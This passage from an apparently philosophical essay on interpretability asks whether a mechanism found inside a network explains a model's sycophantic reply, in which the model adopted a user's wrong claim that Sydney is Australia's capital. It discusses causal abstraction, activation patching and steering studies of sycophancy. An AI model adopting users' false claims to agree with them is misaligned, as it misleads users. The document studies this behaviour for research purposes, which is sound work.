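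Some networks violate some of the proof's assumptions. ReLU can erase differences between inputs, and some language models can't output every token in their vocabulary. The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, so it never runs out of values to assign, but computers round activations. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether anyone can find such translations in practice.

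To answer it, Sutter and colleagues trained small networks on a version of the same/different task until they were over 99% accurate, then tried to match them to three algorithms. One compares both pairs separately, like the circuit above. Another compares only the first pair as a separate step. The third copies the first object and does everything else at once. When the map was a rotation, the scores for the two algorithms that compare pairs fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show that the variables were hard to find there. When the map was non-linear, itself a ten-layer neural network, their scores were close to perfect in every layer. The algorithm that copies the first object scored about 50% with every kind of map. On untrained networks with random weights, the algorithm that compares both pairs still scored over 80% with the most complex map.

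Next they tried the indirect-object task on language models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million weights. Their algorithm differs from the one Wang and colleagues described. It has a single variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB, as in "Mary and John … Mary gave it to", or ABBA, as in "Mary and John … John gave it to". It outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a non-linear map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size perfectly.

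Sutter and colleagues also tracked the scores through training in the 410-million-weight model. The model began to do the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect scores at every stage, including before training. The scores of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's performance and were close to perfect only at the end.

A network with random weights has no mechanism for identifying indirect objects, so the perfect scores must come from the map. These results go further than the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task.

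Geiger and colleagues interpret the evidence differently. They stress that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to identify the maps that the theorem guarantees, and say that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. For the same/different task, this is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, though Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small, since the first object does seem to be recoverable from the activations. But the search succeeded for the two algorithms that compare pairs and for the randomly initialised language models, so the difficulty of finding a map does little to prevent a trivial match.

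### Many matches for one behaviour

Allowing only simple maps would not make the match unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to enumerate the possible explanations. One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and accept either case.

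Méloux and colleagues first started from the network and listed all 85 sub-networks that compute XOR by themselves. For each sub-network, they found an average of 535.8 ways to read its neurons as logical operations consistent with their activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms, matched each one's variables to groups of neurons in every possible way, and tested each match with interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

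As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, but the decrease was no longer significant beyond four operations. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that reproduced those layers' output.

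The counts of sub-networks probably overstate the problem, because they include any that would fail the completeness check Wang and colleagues applied to their circuit. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they pass the intervention test. They also use the neurons as they are, so banning complicated translations would not remove them.

It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Méloux and colleagues concede that they studied toy networks and tasks, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales has to show why.

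### Choosing among matches

The obvious response to the theorem is to permit only linear maps, such as rotations. One argument for this is that later layers begin by taking weighted sums of activations, so they can easily use information that a weighted sum recovers. The Pythia results also support the restriction, since scores tracked the model's ability only when the maps were linear. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that these results favour linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task. A sensible precaution is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores as well, the result is not evidence of a mechanism.

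A linear restriction could also exclude real mechanisms. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. No linear map can separate the two. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although some features in these models need more than one dimension. Starting with linear maps therefore seems reasonable for language models, but a failed linear search doesn't show that a variable is absent.

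Another response is to prefer simpler accounts. We could count the length of the map as well as the length of the algorithm, much as the description-length test counts a rule along with its exceptions. This can rule out an answer sheet for every intervention, because the sheet wouldn't shorten the description. Researchers have used a similar count for probes, which can also score well just by being complex. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a given gain in accuracy is worth. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an account.

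We could also stop requiring a single correct match. Méloux and colleagues mention this option and compare it with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different things but make the same predictions. An explanation might be good enough if it predicts what the network does and lets us control it. How much ambiguity is acceptable in the lower link depends on how the rival accounts differ. We still know which parts produce a model's agreement with users if the accounts all attribute it to the same heads and differ only in how they describe the steps, but not if they attribute it to different heads.

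Geiger and colleagues are more permissive. They accept abstraction under any translation as a minimal notion of implementation because it guarantees control of the network in principle, but add that not every true claim of implementation explains much. They find it hard to see what more we could demand for one precisely specified behaviour of one network at one time. This seems too generous for the lower link. If every algorithm that gives the right answers has a match in the network, finding a match is no reason to believe one algorithm over another. The control that a match provides also depends on a translation that already contains the right answers, so we learn little from it about how the network reaches its answers when nobody intervenes.

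An explanation has to meet further demands when it must cover new inputs, as it nearly always must in practice. Suppose a child can do the same/different task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying she follows the circuit with B₁ and B₂. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should be able to do the task with arrows. If she can't, we would conclude that B₂ stands at best for sameness within a limited range of objects. For the prediction to succeed, she must herself connect the arrows to the variable she already uses for shapes and faces. Similarly, a network has to connect new inputs to the same internal variable without help from a map fitted to those inputs.

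This test catches at least some trivial matches. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the indirect-object task on one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, it scored low. In their other experiments, the maps had generalised to new test cases, so a test set has to differ from the training set in the right way. For the three-variable account of the Sydney reply, the activations that carry the user's answer on questions about capitals should also carry it on questions about chemistry.

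## Whether explanation passes from the mechanism through the pattern to the output

Written out in full, the explanatory chain is an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. The model's tendency to adopt answers that users state helps to explain why it said Sydney.
2. Certain parts of the network help to explain that tendency.
3. If A helps to explain B, and B helps to explain C, then A helps to explain C.
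4. Therefore, those parts of the network help to explain why the model said Sydney.

The upper and lower links supply the first two premises. The remaining premise, that explanation is transitive, has exceptions. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder explains why the hiker ducked, and ducking explains why the hiker survived, but the boulder doesn't explain why the hiker survived. "Explain" may also mean different things in the two links, since the parts of the network make up the tendency, while the tendency has to account for a single event. Philosophers debating laws of nature have argued about this kind of mixed case.

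### Laws as summaries of events

Humeans think that laws of nature are patterns in what happens. In David Lewis's version, the world is a "mosaic" of particular facts, and the laws are the regularities in whichever summary of them best combines simplicity with information. On this view, nothing forces events to obey the laws. A behavioural pattern is like a Humean law if it is only a regularity in the outputs a model has produced.

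Critics object that such laws can't explain anything, because the events make the laws what they are. The same objection applies to a summary of outputs. If "the model tends to agree with users" sums up 1,000 replies, including the Sydney reply, then that reply helps make the summary true. If the summary also explains the reply, the reply seems to help explain itself.

Barry Loewer answered in 2012 that the critics had confused two kinds of explanation. A metaphysical explanation of a fact shows which more fundamental facts ground it, meaning that it holds in virtue of them. A scientific explanation of an event typically cites earlier events and laws. *Grounding at a Distance* quotes Loewer as adding that a metaphysical explanation of something in time must cite facts from the same time. On his view, the mosaic metaphysically explains why a regularity is a law, and the law scientifically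 explains pieces of the mosaic. He sees no circularity because the explanations differ in kind.

Lange (2016), in *Transitivity, self-explanation, and the explanatory circularity argument against Humean accounts*, defends a principle he had proposed three years earlier to connect scientific explanation with grounding. If D helps to ground E, and E helps to explain F scientifically, then D helps to explain F scientifically. So if the Sydney reply helps to ground the summary, and the summary helps to explain the reply scientifically, then the reply helps to explain itself after all.

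In one of his examples, biologists cite a difference in fitness between dark and light moths to explain why one type leaves more offspring on average. If being fitter just meant leaving more offspring, the explanation would be circular, and calling one of the steps metaphysical would not help. Similarly, if "sycophantic" just means "agrees with users at a high rate", a model's sycophancy can't explain its high rate of agreement.

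Anyone who defends the chain needs something like Lange's principle. If D is the parts of the network, E the tendency and F the reply, the principle lets a defender conclude that the parts help to explain the reply. So a defender can't reject the principle to escape the circle and then use it to get from mechanism to output. Duguid (2021) rejects it on behalf of Humeans, arguing that citing a law shows how a case fits into a more general pattern, and that this kind of explanation undermines transitivity. Rejecting the principle might save Humean laws, but it would also remove the chain's third premise.

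Michael Hicks and Peter van Elswyk doubt the principle for another reason. If one kind of relation connects D to E and a different kind connects E to F, they see no reason to think that either connects D to F. Lange replies that the two relations together can connect D to F. He imagines betting a teacher a dollar that, of eight students picked at random, at least two were born on the same day of the week. The teacher pays because he believes he has lost and wants to honour the bet, which is a causal explanation. He lost because there are only seven days in a week, which is a mathematical explanation. Together they explain why he paid. This seems right, so the difference in kind between the upper and lower links is not by itself an objection to the chain.

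### The lion and the electron

Hicks and van Elswyk also offer a counterexample. A lion's presence in a region explains why there are few prey animals there. The position of one electron in the lion's body helps ground the lion's position. But the electron's position doesn't explain the number of prey, since the lion would have kept them away even if the electron had been elsewhere.

Lange shares this intuition and changes his principle to respect it. He could have rejected the intuition instead, because something can help to explain an outcome that would have happened anyway, as when two causes are each enough for it. Many explanations are contrastive, meaning that they cite one fact rather than another to explain why one thing happened rather than another. For "X rather than X′" to explain "Y rather than Y′", X must stand in some explanatory relation to Y, such as helping to cause it. It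 must also be true that X′, had it obtained instead, would or might well have stood in a similar relation to Y′. Lange's revised principle applies only if the contrasts match from one step to the next.

His seesaw example shows what goes wrong when they don't. A seesaw balances rather than tipping to the right because its centre of mass is over the support rather than slightly to the right. Jones, on the right, weighs 90 pounds rather than 120, which helps explain both facts. Smith, on the left, also weighs 90 rather than 120, but that explains why the centre of mass is not further to the left, not why the seesaw doesn't tip to the right.

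The electron fails in a similar way. The lion would still have been there without it, so the electron's presence rather than absence doesn't ground the lion's presence rather than absence. The presence rather than absence of the whole lion-shaped arrangement of particles does ground it, and also explains the scarcity of prey. Like the electron, a single weight in Gemma-2-2B is only one of many parts. More than two billion weights jointly produce the tendency to agree, but the model would almost certainly have the same tendency if one of them were slightly different. The revised principle therefore doesn't imply that each weight explains the Sydney reply.

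Lange thinks the circle survives the revision. Given everything else in the mosaic, a single exception would make "all Fs are G" false, so each instance makes the difference between the generalisation's being a law and not being one. This isn't true of most behavioural patterns, because they have exceptions. Suppose a model adopted the user's wrong answer in 280 of 1,000 cases, including the Sydney one. If it had said Canberra, the count would have been 279, and the model would still have had the tendency. The Sydney reply makes the rate 28.0% rather than 27.9%, but that difference doesn't explain why the model said Sydney rather than Canberra. So by Lange's revised principle, a pattern with exceptions can explain one of its instances without circularity.

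The summary reading still has a problem with the other 279 replies. Together they do make the difference between a record that shows a tendency and one that doesn't. If the tendency consists of the record, and explains why the model produced "Sydney" rather than "Canberra", the revised principle implies that those replies help to explain this one. But the model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so its replies to other users did not influence its reply about Australia. We would have to give up either the principle, as Duguid does, or the idea that a summary of outputs explains any of them.

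### A disposition of the trained weights

Both problems disappear if the pattern is a standing disposition of the trained weights. The disposition consists of facts about what the model would output for prompts of a certain kind, whether or not anyone enters them. We can still describe it without mentioning the network's internals, although its basis is internal. Training fixed the weights before the Sydney conversation began, so the model would have had the same disposition if nobody had asked it about Australia, and the reply is evidence of the disposition rather than part of it.

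Biologists can avoid the problem with the moths in the same way, by treating fitness as a propensity to leave offspring rather than as the number a moth actually leaves. The propensity can explain the number because a moth can have the propensity and still die young.

The disposition covers every prompt of the right kind, including this one, so the explanation might still seem partly circular. Part of having the disposition is being likely to answer "Sydney" to this very prompt, which is close to the reply being explained. But the model would have the general disposition without that part, just as it would have had nearly the same rate of agreement with one reply fewer. The other facts that make up the disposition also bear on this reply in a way that the 279 replies did not, because they depend on the same weights that the model used to compute it.

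If a developer later trains the model on a transcript of the Sydney conversation, the reply may help cause the next version's disposition to agree. This isn't circular either, because the earlier version produced the reply. The lower link, from mechanism to pattern, has to identify the basis of the disposition, though a disposition can still sound like the "dormitive virtue" in Cummins's objection.

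### The dented sphere

Even if a disposition can connect a mechanism to an output, not every part that contributes to the disposition explains the output. Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2012 that grounding isn't transitive, partly because it resembles causation, and almost everyone accepts that there are counterexamples to the transitivity of causation. A seminar handout, *Is Grounding Transitive and Irreflexive?* (2013), describes his example of a sphere with a small dent.

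1. The dent helps to ground the sphere's exact shape, S.
2. Having the exact shape S grounds its being more or less spherical.
3. But the dent doesn't help to ground its being more or less spherical.

The sphere is roughly spherical despite the dent. The heads that Pandey ablated in Gemma-2-2B are much like the dent. Without these heads, the model agreed with wrong opinions 81% of the time instead of 28%, so they help to explain the exact strength of its tendency to agree. If that tendency explains the Sydney reply, unrestricted transitivity implies that the heads help to explain the reply too. But if the heads worked on that prompt as they generally do, they pushed the model towards Canberra, and it answered Sydney despite them.

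Schaffer's solution is to make grounding contrastive, much as Lange does for explanation. The dent accounts for the thing having shape S rather than a slightly smoother shape, but both shapes are roughly spherical. The thing is roughly spherical because it has shape S rather than the shape of a pancake, and the dent doesn't account for that difference. The two steps seemed to connect only because "shape S" didn't specify the alternative.

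"The model has a tendency to agree" also leaves out the alternative. The heads Pandey describes explain why the rate is 28% rather than 81%, but a higher rate would have made "Sydney" more likely. To answer "Why Sydney rather than Canberra?", we need a different contrast at each step.

1. Certain heads carry the user's stated answer to the end of the prompt, rather than carrying no answer. This explains why the model tends to adopt users' wrong answers rather than keep its own.
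2. The model has that tendency, rather than a tendency to keep its own answer. This explains why it said Sydney rather than Canberra after the user's remark.

These contrasts match, and the heads that Chen and colleagues looked for are candidates for this role. The same steps don't explain why the model output "Sydney" rather than "Melbourne", because without the tendency it would have output "Canberra". To explain that, we have to cite the fact that the user said "Sydney" rather than "Melbourne".

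Critics have attacked both the case and the repair. Rodriguez-Pereyra (2015), in *Grounding is not a Strict Order*, objects that Schaffer is inconsistent. He denies that the dent grounds the rough sphericity because the object would have been roughly spherical without the dent. But it would also have been roughly spherical without having exactly shape S, and Schaffer accepts that S grounds the rough sphericity. Rodriguez-Pereyra still thinks that transitivity fails, for a different reason. The fact that Socrates is white makes the proposition "Socrates is white" true. That proposition, just by being a proposition, makes "There are propositions" true. But Socrates being white is not why there are propositions.

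In his example, one step concerns the truth of the proposition and the other its existence. A chain of explanations about a network can fail in the same way. Suppose some attention heads explain why a model agrees so effusively, and its tendency to agree effusively explains why it said Sydney. The answer depended on the model agreeing, but the heads explain only why the agreement was effusive, so the chain doesn't show that they explain the answer.

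Krämer and Roski (2017), in *Difference-making grounds*, defend the transitivity of grounding but not of good explanation. Their version of the sphere example is a ball that is red except for one tiny green spot. The spot helps to ground the ball's exact colouring, which grounds its being at least 99% red. They are inclined to accept that the spot helps to ground the ball's being largely red, but think that citing it would explain nothing, because it makes no difference. If you first paint the spot green, the red paint you then need to make the ball largely red would have been enough without the spot. They call the spot a "subversive double agent", since it would have made a difference only if the ball had not been largely red. Pandey's heads look like double agents of this kind, because anything that produced "Sydney" together with them would also have produced it without them.

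Whether grounding is transitive matters little for the chain if good explanation isn't. A complete description of how the network computed the reply would include Pandey's heads, but someone who wanted to know why the model said Sydney would learn nothing from a sentence that cited only those heads.

Krämer and Roski also argue that the contrastive repair fails. Suppose we contrast the ball's actual colouring with one in which the spot is red but half the ball is green. Part of the difference between these colourings is that the spot is green rather than red. The ball's having the first colouring rather than the second explains why it is largely red rather than half green. So the spot's being green rather than red helps to explain this too, which is absurd. But Lange's condition on contrasts blocks this argument. If the spot had been red, the ball would have been red all over, not half green,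 so the spot doesn't explain the contrast between the two colourings.

Lange's condition also helps with the handout's objection that compares a fact with a set of alternatives instead of one. An explanation of why a model agrees in 28% of cases "rather than at any other rate" would have to show how changing the parts it cites could produce each of the other rates. Ablating Pandey's heads shows only how the rate could have been 81%. Lange's condition is also useful for networks because we can often run the alternative and see what happens.

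### Program explanation and reasons for reasons

Two other accounts relate a pattern to an output without making the pattern the middle link of a chain. In *Program Explanation*, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argue that a property can be causally relevant to an effect without being causally efficacious in producing it, by ensuring that something efficacious is present. For example, boiling water cracks a sealed flask when some molecule hits the glass hard enough to break a bond. The water's temperature doesn't break the bond, but it makes it virtually certain that some molecule will. In their terms, the temperature "programs for" the crack.

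Similarly, the tendency to agree adds nothing to the residual stream, but a model that has it is likely to contain components that carry the user's answer to the output. "Ensures" would be too strong for a tendency that appears in 28% of cases, so the account fits better if we can specify the kinds of question on which the model nearly always adopts the user's answer.

On this account, the heads explain the Sydney reply directly, and the tendency is relevant only because components such as these produce the behaviour. The mechanism doesn't get its explanatory role from the pattern, contrary to what the original argument implied. We can still learn things from the pattern that a record of the heads' activity on one prompt leaves out, such as how the model would respond to a wrong opinion about chemistry. Lange likewise thinks that a higher-level explanation can be indispensable even when a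 lower-level explanation of the same event exists. He mentions natural selection, which unifies cases that have little in common physically.

Bradford Skow proposes that laws are reasons why other facts are reasons, rather than reasons why events happen. On this view, the reason for the Sydney reply would be that the user said Sydney was the capital, and the weights would explain why that remark was a reason for the reply. This matches how most of the experiments work, since researchers change the remark, keep the weights fixed and look inside the network for what connects the remark to the answer. It also makes the third premise unnecessary. The mechanism explains how the remark led to the reply, so we no longer have to show that it explains the reply by explaining a tendency.

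One of Lange's two objections to using this idea to defend Humean laws concerns explanations of general facts. Every attempt to build a machine that produces more energy than it consumes has failed, and scientists explain this by citing the conservation of energy. If laws are only reasons for reasons, their role in this explanation is unclear, because there is no other reason for the law to support. "Why does this model agree with users so often?" is also a question about a general fact. No single remark explains the tendency, so the mechanism has to explain it directly, even if it serves as Skow's reason for a reason in explaining each reply.

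Lange also argues that a fact can't help to explain why something else explains it, any more than it can help to explain itself. He compares this to justifying a rule of inference with an argument that uses the rule. Such an argument is circular even though its conclusion isn't one of its premises. If he is right, we can't use Skow's account to defend reading a pattern as a summary of outputs, and we need the disposition here too.

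Skow also says that when we cite a law such as "all ravens are black" to explain why one raven is black, we imply that the same kind of reason makes each raven black, without saying what it is. Lange says much the same about John Carroll's example of a teacher whose watch is slow and who is surprised to find the whole class already waiting. When he asks why they are there, they answer, "We are always here at 11:20". Their habit doesn't explain why they are there today, but their answer implies that they have come for the usual reason, whatever that is. The answer would mislead him if they had come in that day to get out of the rain.

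### The usual reason, on this prompt

People who explain the Sydney reply by the model's tendency to agree similarly imply that the reply came about in the usual way. They could be wrong even if the upper and lower links both hold. Suppose a set of heads generally produces agreement by carrying the user's opinion forward, but on the Sydney prompt those heads do almost nothing, and other components raise the logit of "Sydney" because the word appears in the prompt next to "Australia". Suppose also that the model would have said Canberra without the user's remark. The reply is then a true instance of sycophantic agreement, but the mechanism behind the general tendency doesn't explain it.

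The chain therefore explains a single output only if the mechanism behind the general pattern also operated in the computation that produced that output. The mechanism's parts must have carried their usual information, and this must have contributed to the difference between the output and the relevant alternative. Activity alone isn't enough, because the parts may be just as active when the model keeps its answer.

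Activation patching on the Sydney prompt can test this. The researchers should choose the heads beforehand, using other prompts, since a search on the Sydney prompt would probably find heads that mattered there but couldn't show that they were the usual ones. They then replace those heads' activations with ones from a matched prompt without the wrong opinion and run the rest of the network. If the heads caused the wrong answer, the output should move back towards Canberra. In the reverse test, they put the heads' activations from the Sydney run into the matched run and see whether "Sydney" appears. Patching in activations from a prompt in which the user said Melbourne would rule out heads that merely signal disagreement, since those should not make the model favour Melbourne.

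Redundant routes make the results harder to interpret. Let D be the logit of "Canberra" minus the logit of "Sydney", so the model favours Canberra when D is above zero. The table uses invented figures, with D set to 4 on the matched prompt and contributions to D assumed to add up. "Others frozen" means the researchers hold the components outside the proposed mechanism at their values from the original Sydney run.

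| What happened on the Sydney prompt | D with the opinion | D after patching the heads | D after patching, others frozen | D with the heads' activity put into the matched run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heads were the only route | −1 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| The heads did the work, but backups take over if they fail | −1 | −0.5 | 4 | −1 |
| The heads and another route were both active, and either was enough | −8 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
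| Another route did the work | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 |

Ordinary patching barely distinguishes heads with backups from heads that did nothing, because the model still outputs Sydney in both cases. Freezing the other components separates the two cases. The backups would have produced the original reply if the first heads hadn't, so they don't explain it. But the researchers must leave the later parts of the proposed mechanism free to change, or they will block the route they are trying to measure. Freezing can also combine activations that no real prompt would produce together, so it helps if the reverse test gives the same result.

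When two active routes are each enough to produce the answer, patching either one leaves the answer unchanged, even with the others frozen. D still moves halfway back, from −8 to −2, which shows that the heads contributed. By Lange's contrastive standard, neither route alone explains why the model said Sydney rather than Canberra, because removing it would not have led to Canberra. The fact that both routes were active, rather than neither, does explain it, just as the whole arrangement of particles explained what one electron couldn't. Researchers have to patch sets of components together to find such cases. Testing every combination of 10 heads takes 1,024 runs, but doing the same for the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit would take about 67 million.

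Conversely, two routes may both be needed to produce the reply. Suppose D falls from 4 to −1, and one set of heads accounts for 30% of the fall and another for 70%. Patching the first set raises D to 0.5, and patching the second raises it to 2.5, so either patch alone restores Canberra. A researcher who tested only one set might attribute the whole reply to it.

The system may also choose its answer at random according to the model's probabilities. If the two cities are the only possible answers, a D of 4 gives "Sydney" a probability of about 2%, and a D of −1 gives it about 73%. Patching can then show that a mechanism raised the probability of "Sydney" from 2% to 73%, but nothing inside the network explains why the random draw produced one city rather than the other.

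An average over many prompts can't replace a test on the prompt in question. If patching certain heads undoes 80% of the effect of users' opinions on average, it may undo about 80% on every prompt, or all of it on four prompts in five and none on the rest. The heads could explain the general pattern in either case, but in the second they explain nothing about the replies to the remaining fifth of prompts.

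## Patterns with several mechanisms, and whether a pattern can stand alone

Two language models may adopt users' wrong answers equally often but use different internal components to do so, and a single model may use different components on different prompts. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, meaning that different mechanisms produce the same pattern. It complicates linking the pattern to mechanisms because the pattern needs several mechanistic explanations instead of one. Some philosophers think the pattern explains its instances regardless of which mechanisms produce it, while others think it is really more than one pattern.

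### Money, jade and mousetraps

Jerry Fodor gave the classic defence of higher-level patterns in *Special Sciences* (1974). Gresham's law in economics says that bad money drives out good. Money may consist of coins, strings of shells or signatures on cheques, which have no interesting physical property in common. Restating the law in physical terms would mean replacing "money" with a very long list of things joined by "or". Fodor argued that no physical law is about the things on such a list, so Gresham's law doesn't reduce to physics. It is still a law, and economists can use it to explain things.

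Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 that differences in mechanism undermine the law itself. "Jade" names two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of jade tested was green, but all of them were jadeite, the tests give no reason to expect nephrite to be green. "All jade is green" is therefore not projectible. Kim thought the same would be true of laws about pain if its mechanisms differed as much between species as Fodor supposed, and that scientists should then look for separate laws and reductions for each species. For language models, this would mean explaining agreement separately in Gemma and Llama, but not in chat models generally.

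Kim's argument is weaker when the instances have a common origin. Mousetraps work by springs, glue or trapdoors, yet we can expect an unfamiliar mousetrap to catch mice, because people make and keep the designs that do. We can't expect it to snap shut, because people don't select mousetraps for snapping shut. Training may play a similar role for language models. If human raters favour agreement, training pushes every model towards it by whatever mechanism is available, so we have some reason to expect agreement in a model that nobody has tested. McCoy and colleagues used the training task, without a mechanism, to predict that probability would affect how well models handle ciphers. But such reasoning only supports predictions about behaviour that training favoured.

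In 2009, Carl Craver discussed when scientists should split a kind because of a difference in mechanism. One rule is that each kind has one mechanism, so researchers who find two mechanisms behind a single set of properties should recognise two kinds. Neuropsychologists reasoned like this when they found that brain damage could destroy people's memory for events but spare their ability to learn skills. Craver pointed out that to apply the rule, someone has to decide which differences matter, since any two mechanisms differ in some detail and any two look alike if described abstractly enough. That decision depends partly on the purpose of the classification.

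### Two ways to add on a clock

Small networks trained on modular addition show how hard this decision can be. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that small transformers do this by converting addition into rotation about a circle.

One of these networks, which added modulo 113, had two mechanisms during training. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that it soon answered every sum in its training set correctly, but few others, because it had memorised the training sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Memorisation and rotation both produced correct answers to the training sums, but only rotation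 gave any reason to expect correct answers to new ones. This supports Kim, since the same record of correct answers was projectible when rotation produced it but not when memorisation did.

The rotation method, which researchers call the clock, places each number on a circle and adds the angles of a and b. On a 12-hour clock, it gives each possible answer c the score cos(2π(a + b − c)/12), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others. A network has to multiply coordinates to compute this score, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

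*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described a second method, the pizza, which averages the two points. The midpoint between 9 o'clock and 5 o'clock lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, halfway from the centre to the edge. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 2 lies on the line through 1 and 7, so the network can find the answer from the line a midpoint falls on. This uses absolute values instead of multiplication, and ReLU neurons can compute absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The pizza score is the clock score multiplied by |cos(π(a − b)/12)|, which is the midpoint's distance from the centre.

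| Sum | Clock score of 2 | Clock score of 1 and 3 | Pizza score of 2 | Pizza score of 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods answer 9 + 5 correctly, though the pizza method has a smaller margin. The pizza method fails on 10 + 4 because those numbers lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. 9 + 3 and 8 + 2 have the same midpoint but different answers. Adding circles on which the numbers wrap around faster would not help. With an odd number of turns, opposite pairs still have their midpoint at the centre, and with an even number, the network can't distinguish answers that are six apart.

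Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, for which no two numbers are exactly opposite, so the extra factor never reaches zero, though it can fall to about 0.03. They compared a network whose attention weights were fixed with a standard one. Both normally used several circles. With only one circle left, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. The standard network got 100% right with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the fixed-attention network used the pizza method and the standard one used the clock method.

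Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later challenged this conclusion in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the two trained networks and examined all the neurons tuned to one frequency together. In both networks the activations filled a disc, and two dimensions captured over 99% of their variation. If the standard network placed each sum on the edge of a circle, its activations should have formed a ring. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

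McCracken and colleagues also argue, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that both networks carry out one abstract algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and when divided by 4. In the pizza network, one group of neurons favours answers about four apart. Other groups favour other spacings, and only the right answer gets support from every group.

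Despite these results, the two networks may still differ, because the shared disc describes the input to the first layer of neurons and they could process it differently afterwards. That would explain why only one of them lost accuracy at particular differences when Zhong and colleagues removed circles. Whether the networks have one mechanism or two then depends on what we want to explain, as Craver's argument suggests. We can explain why an intact network answers 2 by saying that it combines evidence from several circles, but to explain why a damaged one fails on some sums and not others, we need the detail on which the networks differ.

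### Sycophancy inside the network

Researchers have looked inside the network to find out whether the word "sycophancy" covers several patterns. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise with genuine agreement, in which the model repeats a correct claim. They introduced the users as mathematics professors, so that praise for simple arithmetic would clearly be excessive. They used one set of arithmetic problems and eight sets of factual statements, and kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when asked plainly.

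They computed a steering direction for each behaviour and measured the cosine between directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers but only 0.07 by layer 25, then partly converged again. The praise direction's cosine with each of them stayed below 0.2 throughout. The same arrangement appeared in four other models, with 4 to 70 billion weights.

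When Vennemeyer and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement, the rate of that behaviour changed by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers. The larger of the changes in the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. Steering against genuine agreement reduced it by 8.7 points, with an average side effect of 0.4 points. They conclude that the behaviours are causally separable.

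This experiment is weaker evidence about the two kinds of agreement than it looks. Before steering, the model agreed with practically every correct claim and almost no wrong ones. If it had a single tendency to agree, strengthening that tendency would increase agreement with wrong claims, but agreement with correct claims could hardly rise. Weakening it would reduce agreement with correct claims, but agreement with wrong ones was already near zero. The researchers steered in just these two ways, so a single tendency could have produced much the same results.

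A harder set of questions gives a better test, because both rates could move. Before steering, 49.8% of Qwen3-30B's outputs agreed with misinformation and 6.2% agreed with true claims. Steering along the sycophantic direction moved agreement with misinformation between 45.3% and 52.7%, while agreement with true claims stayed between 6.0% and 6.3%. Steering along the genuine direction moved agreement with true claims between 5.3% and 9.1%, and agreement with misinformation between 49.6% and 50.7%. Each direction still affected its own kind of agreement more than the other, but only by a few points, even though the steering was eight times as strong as in the main experiment.

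The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is stronger. If they shared a source, steering towards praise should have raised agreement with wrong claims, which had plenty of room to rise. In Qwen3-30B, this steering had almost no effect on either kind of agreement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the side effect on agreement was larger, at 7.9 points, but praise changed by 38.8 points. However, the praise examples were all artificial, and neither of the more realistic benchmarks tests praise.

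An account of how the model produces flattery therefore can't supply the lower link for the Sydney reply. "It tends to agree with users" may also be too broad, because it includes agreement with true claims. The early layers seem to represent agreement with true and false claims alike, so an account of those layers could explain the broad pattern. Explaining the narrower pattern, adopting wrong answers, would require an account of the later layers. Even there, the directions for the two kinds of agreement may differ partly because of whether the repeated claim is true, a distinction Pandey also found in the activations. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

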